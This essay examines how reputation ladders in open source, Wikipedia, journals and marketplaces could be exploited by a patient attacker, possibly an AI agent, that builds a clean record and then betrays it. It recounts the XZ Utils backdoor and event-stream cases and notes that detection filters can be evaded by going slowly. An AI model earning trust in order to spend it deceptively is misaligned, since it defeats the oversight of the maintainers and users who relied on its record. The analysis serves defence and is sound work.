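# How AI agents could build and betray trust in open source, Wikipedia, peer review and marketplaces

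## How a record of contributions becomes authority

A reputation system is any arrangement, formal or informal, that uses a participant's past conduct to decide how much to trust them now. Seller ratings on an online marketplace are a formal example. Open-source programmers often do the same thing informally when they give more say to people whose earlier code turned out well. Open-source projects, Wikipedia, scientific journals and marketplaces all depend on reputation systems. In each, a person who starts with no standing can gain powers that newcomers don't have, such as releasing software to millions of users or deciding which papers a journal prints.

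AI systems can now do much of the work that earns people that standing. An AI agent could build a good record through small, honest contributions and then use the resulting authority once to do harm, as a few patient human insiders have done. How seriously to take that possibility depends a good deal on what a record proves about its holder.

### Why past conduct stands in for inspection

Institutions rely on reputations largely because they cannot examine every contribution completely. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides which changes enter the project and who may release it, but doesn't have enough time to read every proposed line and judge it on its merits alone. AutoGPT, an open-source project for building AI agents, had around 150 proposed changes waiting when one of its engineers, Nicholas Tindle, gave an interview in May 2026 for GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first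 now. Is your project?* (GitHub is the site where most such projects keep their code). At half an hour each, reviewing those changes would take one person 75 hours, and more would arrive in the meantime. Elsewhere, people must decide before they can inspect what they are getting, as when an eBay buyer pays before the parcel arrives.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. It argues that when a firm lets teams direct themselves, trust has to replace supervision because observing employees directly becomes impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adds that, past some threshold, the more one monitors and constrains a person, the less one is trusting them.

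A public record makes this kind of trust less risky, partly because it shows what someone can do and tends to do. It also gives them a reason to behave well, since people who expect to be judged later on what they do today have something to lose by cheating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect the "shadow of the future". It is absent when strangers deal with each other only once and leave no record. A seller may never meet the same buyer again, but the next buyer will read what the last one wrote. A series of single deals therefore gives the seller some of the same incentive as a long relationship, provided the seller can't simply register again under a new name.

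*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies this reasoning to markets in which AI agents delegate tasks to people and to one another. The paper uses "reputation" for an agent's public, verifiable history and "trust" for the private threshold that each delegator sets for a given task, so an agent with an excellent reputation may still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task. In this scheme, an agent with little trust works under mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while an agent with a high reputation works with hardly any intervention, which saves the delegator the effort of checking.

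The scheme is a proposal, but human institutions already follow the pattern. When they promote people, they give them more power and check their work less, so the people who could do the most damage often get the least scrutiny.

### Four ladders

A newcomer to an open-source project usually begins with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that a maintainer may merge or refuse. Some projects write down the steps that follow. *Community Membership* sets them out for Volcano, which schedules large computing jobs across many machines. A prospective member must have already contributed and must find two approvers as sponsors. An approver needs two maintainers as sponsors, extensive experience in some part of the project and a history of both writing and reviewing code, and in return gets write access to specific packages. The *Contributor Ladder* for Gateway API, a networking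 project, has four steps: member, reviewer, approver and maintainer. It also includes a warning that having the access to merge a change does not mean one should, but this is a norm that someone with the access could ignore.

Other projects have no fixed path. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, describe different ways in. One did security work after failing to get the founder's attention, one went looking for a Microsoft Teams plugin, and one began by working out how to help people asking questions in the voice chat. Whatever the route, the record consists of merged code, reviews and the good opinion of existing members. It eventually allows a contributor to merge other people's changes and publish releases, which most users install without reading the code.

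Wikipedia's software publicly logs every edit under the account that made it. After enough edits and enough days, an account automatically gains some rights, such as editing pages that are closed to the newest users. An editor has to request stronger tools, and an administrator reviews the editor's history before granting them. An editor who wants to become an administrator goes before the wider community, whose members may read through years of the candidate's edits and disputes before giving an opinion. Administrators can delete pages, lock them against editing and block other accounts.

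Academic publishing has no common log of that sort. An author's record is a list of published papers, and journal editors invite reviewers mainly from among people who have published on the subject. A reviewer reads unpublished manuscripts in confidence and recommends for or against them. Editors can tell from the journal's files and their own memories whether someone's reviews were careful and on time, but outsiders mostly cannot. Researchers with a good name for both their papers and their reviews may become editors, who choose the reviewers and decide what the journal accepts.

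On a marketplace the record is mostly numbers. eBay's early system let buyer and seller rate each other plus one, zero or minus one after a sale, and displayed a running total beside each screen name. Marketplaces now also count things like late shipments and disputes. A top-rated seller gets a badge, better placement in search results, and buyers who will pay, sometimes at a higher price, for goods they have not seen. But the total doesn't distinguish a hundred sales of postcards from a hundred sales of cameras. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar weakness in any simple ledger for AI agents, because an agent could inflate its score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

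### Competence and good intent

Trusting someone with authority means relying on both their ability to do the job and their willingness to do it properly. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three qualities that can vary independently: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it) and integrity (holding to principles that this person finds acceptable). Benevolence and integrity can be treated together here as good intent. A record of good work is much better evidence of ability than of good intent.

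When a contributor repairs a difficult bug, the repair is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of good intentions. Someone without the skill could hardly have done it, except by luck or copying, but a skilled contributor with bad intentions could have, and has every reason to if they hope to become a maintainer.

A record of sound contributions can be strong evidence of skill without being evidence of honesty. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a skilled programmer's pull requests are sound nine times in ten, and an unskilled programmer's three times in ten. Each sound pull request then triples the odds that the sender is skilled, and ten in a row multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But an honest skilled programmer and an equally skilled one who is waiting for merge rights before doing harm both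 send sound work nine times in ten, so no number of sound pull requests changes the odds that a skilled sender is honest.

A record of contributions carries some information about intent, because most people who mean harm are not patient. Someone who gives in to temptation on one contribution in five has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance (0.8⁵⁰) of making fifty clean contributions in a row, so a run that long is strong evidence that a contributor is not that kind of person. A long record therefore screens out impulsive and careless people very well, but it does almost nothing to screen out someone who has decided to wait before doing harm.

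Reputation systems also make it harder to infer intent from a record, because they reward good conduct and so give people a reason to behave well even without good intentions. As long as the next sale depends on shipping promptly, a seller who cares only about that sale behaves just like one who ships promptly out of decency.

People seem to recognise that honesty is easier to fake than skill, at least when they judge extreme characters. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier experiments in which participants thought it unlikely that a very unintelligent person could pass for a highly intelligent one. The same participants thought a very dishonest person would be more likely to try acting very honestly for a reward than a very honest person would be to try acting very dishonestly. Rusconi and colleagues then ran four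 studies of moderate traits, the first with 48 Italian undergraduates, and found a different pattern. Participants judged a fair person more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person to behave fairly. These studies measured what people expect of others, not how dishonest people act. Still, anyone who thinks that unfair people seldom behave fairly will read too much into a run of fair behaviour. Reviewers may make this mistake because the typical contributor looks moderate.

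Counts of past work can fail even as evidence of skill. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a contributor's pull requests the project had merged, and maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trustworthiness. Vincent Koc, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that people then began duplicating other contributors' pull requests to build credibility. The team now gives more weight to test screenshots, transcripts of the contributor's exchanges with an AI agent, and signs that the contributor has thought about the feature. These are sensible things to ask for, but again they are mainly tests of competence.

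### What an autonomous agent is

An autonomous agent here means an AI model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. OpenClaw is a convenient example because many people run it. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 it had about 388,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark or recommend a project.

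OpenClaw is free software that runs on the user's own device, connects to an existing AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT, and lets that model run commands, handle files and exchange messages. It breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and tries to work around whatever goes wrong. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes forwarding the assistant some voice memos to transcribe. It downloaded and installed transcription software from GitHub, then saved the transcripts to a document on the desktop. Later, at Béchard's request, it set up what it needed to make phone calls and called him.

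How much a human being decides in all this varies enormously. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises their five levels:

- operator: the user directs everything and the agent acts on command;
- collaborator: user and agent plan and carry out the work together;
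- consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences;
- approver: the agent comes to the user only when it needs a go-ahead in specified risky situations;
- observer: the user can watch, and that is all.

An autonomous agent as defined above belongs at the approver or observer level. Feng and colleagues had already placed the coding agents Devin and SWE-agent at the approver level in June 2025. They listed keeping users from drifting into meaningless approvals as an open problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

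With software like OpenClaw, however, the level depends largely on settings. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, the agent by default runs commands on the user's real machine without asking for approval. The operator can instead have it ask before each command, run only commands on a list, or run none. Also by default, the agent wakes every 30 minutes (every hour with some logins) to check whether anything needs attention. The operator can write a checklist for it to follow. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the model decides what to do if there is no checklist file.

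One operator might choose the project, read each change and submit it personally, while another sets a broad goal and checks on the agent once a week. The pull request looks much the same to a maintainer in both cases. Some tools label their work, and AutoGPT's team could recognise changes by Claude from a line attached to each one. Such a label identifies the tool but doesn't show how closely anyone supervised it.

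For the same reason, it is harder to tell whose competence and intent an agent's record reflects. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, caution that good past results from a language model do not guarantee good future ones. Their example is an agent that books sensible flights to one conference, but the next time books the return for the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. Agents have become more reliable since. But the operator can connect a different model to the same account, or give the old one new instructions, without changing the account's history. Tomašev and colleagues describe a trustworthy agent that faithfully carries out a malicious person's orders. The agent's good record would be accurate, but an onlooker could learn nothing about the person from it.

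### What agents can do on the lower rungs

Agents can now do useful entry-level work in all four systems, and the evidence from open source is especially direct. A large share of AutoGPT's waiting pull requests came from agents, so the project put instructions where agents would find them and required tests before a merge. GitHub reports that the project now almost never receives pull requests that do not work; the usual complaint is that working code does not fit the project's plans. A human still has to sign the contributor licence agreement, because agents handle its web login badly. At OpenClaw, maintainers merged some first-time contributions from people with no background in programming, who had an agent write the change and then finished it with a maintainer's help.

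On Wikipedia, agents can repair citations, correct errors and tidy prose. In academic publishing they can draft papers and write review reports, and on marketplaces they can list goods, answer buyers and complete freelance jobs such as coding or translation. Institutions have different rules about whether agents may do this work. These are small jobs that others can check fairly quickly, the kind newcomers have always used to start a record.

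## What it means to build trust in order to spend it, and the XZ Utils case

Small jobs earn a newcomer some trust, and a person can set out to earn trust with the aim of misusing it. The strategy has three parts:

1. The participant makes contributions that are sound in themselves.
2. Those contributions bring authority or credibility.
3. The participant later does something harmful that depends on this authority or credibility, and so betrays the people who granted it.

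The build phase is the period in which an account earns trust in this way. Spending trust means using the authority or credibility gained in the build phase to do something that others would otherwise have refused or checked.

A contribution is sound in itself if a maintainer who knew everything about the sender would still want it. A patch with a concealed flaw fails that test, however useful it looks. The third condition excludes harm that the participant could have done without a track record. A veteran Wikipedia editor who vandalises a page that anyone can edit has let people down, but does not meet this condition, because a newcomer could have done the same.

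A contributor can spend trust even without merge rights, by sending a bad change to a reviewer who has stopped reading their work closely. *Anomalicious* (2021), which presents a tool for spotting unusual commits (recorded changes to a project's code), cites earlier research in which reviewers' trust in an author affected how rigorously they checked the work.

### Whether the plan must exist from the start

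The three conditions don't specify when the participant decided to betray anyone. Suppose a maintainer works honestly for five years and then takes a bribe to publish a release with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that run it. The contributions were sound, they earned the maintainer the authority to publish, and the harmful release depended on that authority. The release harms users as much as it would have if the maintainer had planned it from the start.

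This maintainer did not build trust *in order to* spend it. But outsiders can rarely observe when a plan began, so a definition that depended on this would leave many real cases unclassifiable. It seems better to require only that the betrayal is deliberate, and to keep the term "patient attacker" for someone who already had the plan while building trust.

Economic theory gives some reason not to draw the line too sharply. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies a repeated game in which a patient seller wants to win the trust of short-sighted buyers but always stands to gain something by cheating them. Sellers differ in how much they would gain, and buyers cannot see the amount. If maintainers are like these sellers, some maintainers with honest records have never been offered enough to betray that trust.

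It matters for defence when a contributor decides to betray a project. Vetting them before promotion might uncover an existing plan, but it can't uncover one formed later. Requiring two maintainers to approve every release would hinder both the patient attacker and the bribed maintainer.

In a replacement, the maintainer sells the account or hands it over, and the new holder uses borrowed reputation, which is trust the account has because of its earlier owner's work. This does not meet the second condition, because the person who betrays the project never earned the authority.

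Retraining an AI agent is harder to classify because it depends on whom the project trusted. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for reputation metrics in open source, allows the trusted party to be a human, an autonomous coding agent, or an agent paired with its operator. If the project trusted the operator, an operator who retrains the agent to do harm, or connects a different model, has only changed tools, and all three conditions hold. If the project trusted the agent, retraining is closer to replacement, because the record comes from an earlier version of the model. If an update changes the agent's conduct without anyone intending it, there may be no betrayal, although the old record is no longer good evidence about the account.

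### How it differs from other kinds of abuse

Several better-known abuses overlap with this strategy but lack at least one of its parts.

- **Spam** consists of contributions that are worthless or harmful from the first one. Spammers rely on volume and need nobody's trust.
- **A Sybil attack** means creating many identities in order to gain more influence than one participant should have, for instance by voting twenty times. It works through the number of identities, and none of them needs a good record.
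- **Sockpuppet pressure** makes one person's wish look like the wish of several. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose controller presents it as a separate person. A related abuse is "ballot-stuffing", the name that *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) gives to a group's false recommendations for a bad participant.
- **Account theft** gives the thief a borrowed reputation, with no build phase of the thief's own.
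- **Leaving a bad record behind** is possible wherever people have cheap pseudonyms, identities that they can drop and replace at little cost. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* calls this "whitewashing". Its purpose is to escape a bad reputation, whereas a patient attacker first acquires a good one.

An attacker can combine these tactics. Each identity in a Sybil attack could build its own trust, and after the betrayal the attacker could whitewash by starting again under a new identity. In the XZ Utils case, sockpuppets probably helped a patient contributor get promoted to maintainer.

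### XZ Utils: from first patch to shared control

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and most Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Debian and Fedora) include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. Several distributions had modified OpenSSH, which handles remote logins to servers, so that it also loaded XZ's compression library. Anyone who controlled XZ's releases therefore had a way into the login program on a very large number of computers.

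The programmer Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructed the attack from public messages and code. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a small settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a second patch, for an apparent problem in building the software, and then others that Cox considers fine even in retrospect. Jia Tan had also begun to review other people's code by mid-November. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and judged these reviews reasonable, even when the code was fairly complicated.

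This early work got Collin's attention and gave him some confidence in Jia Tan's ability. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address on 7 February 2022, and had accepted four patches by late April.

The complaints began on 22 April, when an account named Jigar Kumar wrote that patches spent years on the mailing list. On 19 May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow, said that Jia Tan had been helping off the list and might have a bigger role in future, and admitted that something had to change. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited how much he could care for the project, and reminded the list that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens expressed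 sympathy about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over part of the work.

On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. He notes that many of their addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data breaches. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) reports that some accounts' encryption keys were created on the day of their first message or a few days before. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses one name, told The Intercept that the accounts fit the usual pattern of sockpuppet networks, but that this could be a coincidence.

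If the accounts pressuring Collin were sockpuppets, they could make him feel that the project urgently needed another maintainer. They had no record of their own and could not have taken the job, but Jia Tan had become a candidate by submitting sound patches. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, so the pressure may have hastened a promotion that was coming anyway.

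Jia Tan then gradually gained authority over the project. In October 2022 Jia Tan joined its organisation on GitHub, and in November bug reports started going to both maintainers. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly, the first clear sign in Cox's timeline that Jia Tan could change the code without Collin's approval. Cox dates the first release Jia Tan built to March 2023. Two days after that release, Jia Tan changed the settings of oss-fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, so that its reports on XZ went to Jia Tan. In January 2024 the project's web page moved to a site Jia Tan controlled.

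Merge rights let Jia Tan add code without a second person reviewing it. Release rights meant that distributions would accept Jia Tan's packages as the project's official releases, and the bug reports could give early warning of anything found in testing. But Collin writes on his page about the incident that Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, and never to the main website or the original code repositories.

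Most of Jia Tan's work in this period was dull. Przymus and Durieux classified the lines Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and maintained the automated tests. Reviewers seldom study such work closely, and it keeps an account visibly active.

### The betrayal and its discovery

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged hidden backdoor code into XZ Utils, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. A revised version, 5.6.1, followed on 9 March. On affected systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

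This act depended directly on the authority Jia Tan had earned. The backdoor took effect only through the release packages, which Jia Tan personally built and signed. A stranger could have proposed changes to the code but could not have issued an official release.

Jia Tan also used this credibility outside the project. Three days after the first release, Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version into that distribution, and in late March asked Ubuntu to adopt it. When a testing tool called Valgrind began to report errors in the library, Jia Tan published a purported fix, which Cox describes as an effective misdirection. People would presumably have been more suspicious of the same fix if it had come from an unknown account.

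Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because it slowed his computer. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power and that he had also seen the Valgrind errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. Freund, who stresses that he is not a security researcher, at first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to XZ itself. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and the public the next day, about five weeks after the first bad release.

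The versions with the backdoor had by then reached development and test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few systems in ordinary use. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone exploiting it. Slow code, rather than Jia Tan's conduct, had given the attack away. If the code had run a little faster, more distributions might well have shipped it.

### What is still unknown about Jia Tan

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (July 2026) still described the person's identity as unknown. Molly said in 2024 that there was no indication whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the operation fitted APT29, a group that many analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but he was judging by its style. The patience and skill of the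 operation suggest considerable resources but don't prove that a team carried it out.

The commits are weak evidence of where Jia Tan was. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the time zones attached to them and found 676 at UTC+8, which covers China among other places, 10 at UTC+3 and 4 at UTC+2. Some people read the exceptions as slips that revealed a real location. Collin offers mundane explanations in review notes on Tukaani, the project's website. For instance, he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to record a commit in the other's name, and one supposedly suspicious commit carries Collin's name because he had done much of the work.

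It is also uncertain when the plan began. Just after the disclosure, Persson wrote on a Fedora mailing list that either the attacker had prepared for a long time or someone had broken into an honest developer's accounts. Freund considered the break-in less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over a few weeks. That is a good argument against a brief intrusion, but a weaker one against a quiet, permanent handover of the account, which would make this a case of borrowed reputation.

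The 2022 complaints are the best evidence for an early plan. If whoever controlled Jia Tan also controlled those accounts, they wanted power over the project almost two years before using it for harm. A June 2023 contribution from an account named Hans Jansen may also point to an early plan, because it added a feature that the backdoor later needed. In March 2024, Jansen urged Debian to adopt the new version. But the feature was a plausible speed improvement, and Collin merged it. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether it was part of the attack. According to Collin's notes, the first commit that prepared for the backdoor was made in January 2024. On balance, it seems most likely that the attack was planned from the start, or close to it. Even if Jia Tan decided on it later, the case would meet the three conditions as long as the same person or group held the account throughout.

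### Event-stream: authority after a few weeks

Jia Tan waited more than two years, but an attacker doesn't always have to. Event-stream was a small JavaScript package on npm, the main public registry for such packages. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, users downloaded it more than 1.5 million times a week, and over 1,500 other packages depended on it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages and largely lost interest in this one.

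Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* begins its account of the attack on 5 August 2018, when a user calling himself Antonio Macias published a harmless package named flatmap-stream. An account named right9ctrl then offered to help Tarr with event-stream and to make it use the new package. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights. By 4 September, on the dates in CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl had released a version of event-stream that depended on flatmap-stream, which came to contain malicious code. (CNCF is the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which keeps a catalogue of such attacks.)

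The target was Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet that used event-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that the code looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and collected their private keys. As with XZ, a side effect exposed the attack. Hillel Wayne recounts that the code called an outdated cryptographic function and a programmer noticed the resulting warning.

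Tarr published an explanation that November, *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). He said he had created the code for fun and given it away because that was easy, and he warned that many other packages had become a burden to their authors. An author in that position may hand over control to almost anyone who offers to take it.

The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Synopsys quotes, described the method as making a few small, positive contributions, getting access, and then releasing a malicious patch. This barely meets the definition, because right9ctrl had earned only a little trust from Tarr and none from the people who installed the package. Those people relied on the reputation event-stream had gained under Tarr, and most of the trust right9ctrl spent came from that reputation. How long an attacker must spend building trust evidently depends less on how many people use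 a package than on how eager its maintainer is to hand it over.

### The Minnesota patches: a test of review

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, sent patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, under false names. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers called them "hypocrite commits" and said they stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the kernel. The work became a scandal in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, refused further contributions from the university.

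This episode fits the definition badly, although people often mention it alongside XZ. The flawed patches were themselves the attack, rather than sound contributions that led to a later one. The researchers also had no significant standing to betray under their false names. They were testing whether a reviewer would notice a subtle flaw in a small, plausible patch from someone unknown.

*Trust in Motion* (2022) does treat the episode as a case of growing trust. It models the behaviour of the researchers, their aliases and the maintainers over 14 weeks from August to November 2020 as three trajectories of "trust ascendancy", and uses the distance between the maintainers' and the attackers' behaviour as an indicator of trust. Some goodwill may have built up, but the researchers never gained the power to merge code or publish a release, and their patches still had to pass review. O'Reilly's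 *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* similarly observes that most such attacks slip bad code past a maintainer, while the XZ attack succeeded in inserting a corrupt one.

The university's reputation suffered instead. Kernel developers no longer trusted work from people connected with it, so they had to re-inspect more than 400 earlier commits that they had accepted in good faith. They found the great majority sound.

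### When the records are identical

Collin had to do the same with Jia Tan's work. His notes go through the commits month by month from December 2022, and the most common entry by far is "OK". His complaints are usually about style, small bugs or needless complexity, as one might expect with any colleague. One large change looks rather frightening, but Collin says that Jia Tan made it at his request and that it is good. Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects, so the malicious share was below 2 per cent.

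The central difficulty with the strategy is that an honest contributor and one who will betray the project can have identical records until the betrayal, like the two equally skilled programmers described earlier. Jia Tan's record in the XZ case may not have matched an honest contributor's perfectly. After the discovery, other projects hurriedly removed some of Jia Tan's earlier changes, and investigators were re-examining one of the first. Przymus and Durieux mention rapid changes in expertise and an unusual investment of time as possible warning signs, but add that enthusiastic, skilled newcomers often behave in the same way. An open-source developer writing on bentsukun.ch (2024) similarly observed that Jia Tan became a co-maintainer in a way that is common in open source and usually harmless, by turning up with patches when the maintainer had lost energy.

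Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, tried to find people like Jia Tan in XZ and 19 similar projects using only contribution data. One filter selected contributors who had begun merging their own pull requests, without anyone else's review, soon after they first appeared. It matched Jia Tan, who had done so after 10 months, and three others. Another selected people who had written a large share of a project's commits but had been active for only a small part of its lifetime. Jia Tan had written 17.4 per cent of XZ's commits while active for 12.5 per cent of its lifetime. This filter also matched three other people, one of whom the first filter had already matched.

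All five of the others appeared to be legitimate, but in each case the evidence for this was something other than their pattern of contributions. One looked worse than Jia Tan on the first measure, because they started merging unreviewed work after two months and did so 43 times, compared with Jia Tan's 24. This person had met the former maintainer face to face before taking over the project. Nealon cleared the rest mainly through employers' email addresses, official lists of maintainers and work that predated the data.

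Nealon still considers the filters useful because they flagged very few people, and that seems fair if they are used to choose whom to look at more closely. But she built them around the one attacker already known, so her results are weak evidence of how many unknown attackers they would catch. The rarity of attackers also makes false positives a problem. The first filter flagged three apparently honest people among roughly 2,000, or 0.15 per cent. At that rate, if one contributor in 10,000 were a patient attacker and the filter caught every one of them, it would still flag about 15 honest people for each attacker. An attacker who knew the thresholds could also evade the filters by going more slowly.

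Automated scores have the same blind spot. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulates a reputation scheme for the companies that make and handle computer chips. Some simulated participants behave well for 500,000 transactions and then badly for another 500,000. Their scores eventually fall to about the level of participants who misbehaved from the beginning, from which the paper concludes that the switch brings no long-term advantage. That is reassuring if the harm comes in many small instalments. It helps much less when a single release could do most of the damage, because the score can only fall after the bad conduct starts. (Whether a single betrayal is worth the wait is a question of payoffs.)

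Since XZ, people who buy and secure software have favoured two different responses. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarises an industry meeting where one participant described a policy of treating every commit as possibly malicious, whoever sends it, and others agreed. This policy ignores contributors' records, so it doesn't matter if an attacker's record looks the same as an honest contributor's. But it requires the thorough inspection that projects rely on reputations to avoid, and a maintainer like Collin had no time for it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a government meeting where participants instead emphasised knowing who had developed and supplied the software.

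Identity checks would have been a real obstacle for Jia Tan. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that many open-source developers never meet, which makes it hard to verify who a maintainer is. It contrasts this with Debian, whose package maintainers vouch for one another's identities in person. A person with a verified name has more to lose and is easier to find after an attack. But a verified name is poor evidence of intent, and it would not stop a maintainer who works honestly for five years and then takes a bribe.

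## When betraying a reputation pays more than keeping it

A maintainer who works honestly for five years and then takes a bribe has presumably decided that the bribe is worth more than the position. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is an early mathematical model of this kind of decision. In the model, a listener must repeatedly decide whether to believe an informant whose motives are unknown. The informant may be a friend, who shares the listener's interests and always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the listener decides wrongly. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, because a small lie would gain little and destroy all future credibility, and lies when a decision is important enough to be worth losing that credibility.

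In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) applied the idea to politics. They argued that an enemy has reason to act like a friend to get better opportunities later, and that a partnership lasts until one side exploits the other's trust. Sobel's informant becomes credible by giving the listener accurate and valuable information or performing useful services, so an enemy has to help the listener before harming them.

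The listener might try to control how quickly the decisions become important. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a game where an adviser informs a listener who makes the decisions and may be secretly biased. A biased listener who acts on the bias reveals it and gets no more useful advice. If the possible bias is large and the adviser is suspicious enough at the start, the best arrangement for both is to begin with unimportant decisions and make each one more important than the last by a fixed ratio. This keeps a biased listener indifferent between acting on the bias now and waiting.

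The larger the possible bias, the less important the first decisions must be and the faster importance must grow from one decision to the next. If each of five decisions is four times as important as the one before, the first carries 0.3 per cent of the total importance and the last carries 75 per cent. This postpones most of the risk but does not remove it. A biased decision-maker who reaches the last round will act on the bias, because no later decisions depend on their reputation.

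### Why newcomers pay dues

Sobel's enemy can't recover from a lie, but online a liar can often return under another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible when people can change names freely. In each round of their game, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the past moves made under each name.

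If identifiers are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the player is likely to leave first. If identifiers are replaceable, the cheater can return as a newcomer, and others will cooperate again. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone once anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

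A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues, meaning that they have to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. This makes a new identifier worth less than an old one with a clean record. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. A cheat has a 90 per cent chance of still being there for the next round, and would then lose 1.9 on average by returning as a newcomer if established players always demanded dues. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, against a gain of 1 from cheating, so established players need to demand dues only about 58 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 1.71) to deter cheating.

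Honest newcomers lose out because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. With these numbers, a newcomer expects to lose about 1.05 in the first round, slightly more than a round of full cooperation is worth. Those who stay recover about half of this on average by collecting dues from later arrivals. Average payoffs are roughly 5 per cent lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, as long as changing names is free.

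Traders of cards for the game Magic imposed dues by requiring the person without an established reputation to send a card first and hope the other would reciprocate. An entry fee would be a more explicit form of dues, but one high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick mention that newcomers could instead post a bond and forfeit it for misconduct. A central authority would have to judge who had misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick thought people on the internet would often distrust one.

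They preferred what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one per community, such as a group of related support forums. With suitable cryptography, even the intermediary doesn't know which identifier belongs to whom. Players can use other names, but everyone treats those with suspicion. Since someone with a once-in-a-lifetime identifier can't escape a bad record, others can trust newcomers from the start, and nearly full cooperation returns.

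Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly blamed disposable identities, rather than anonymity, for most failures of accountability online. They proposed giving each person one virtual persona at in-person gatherings. Someone could still exploit such schemes by borrowing other people's real identities, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

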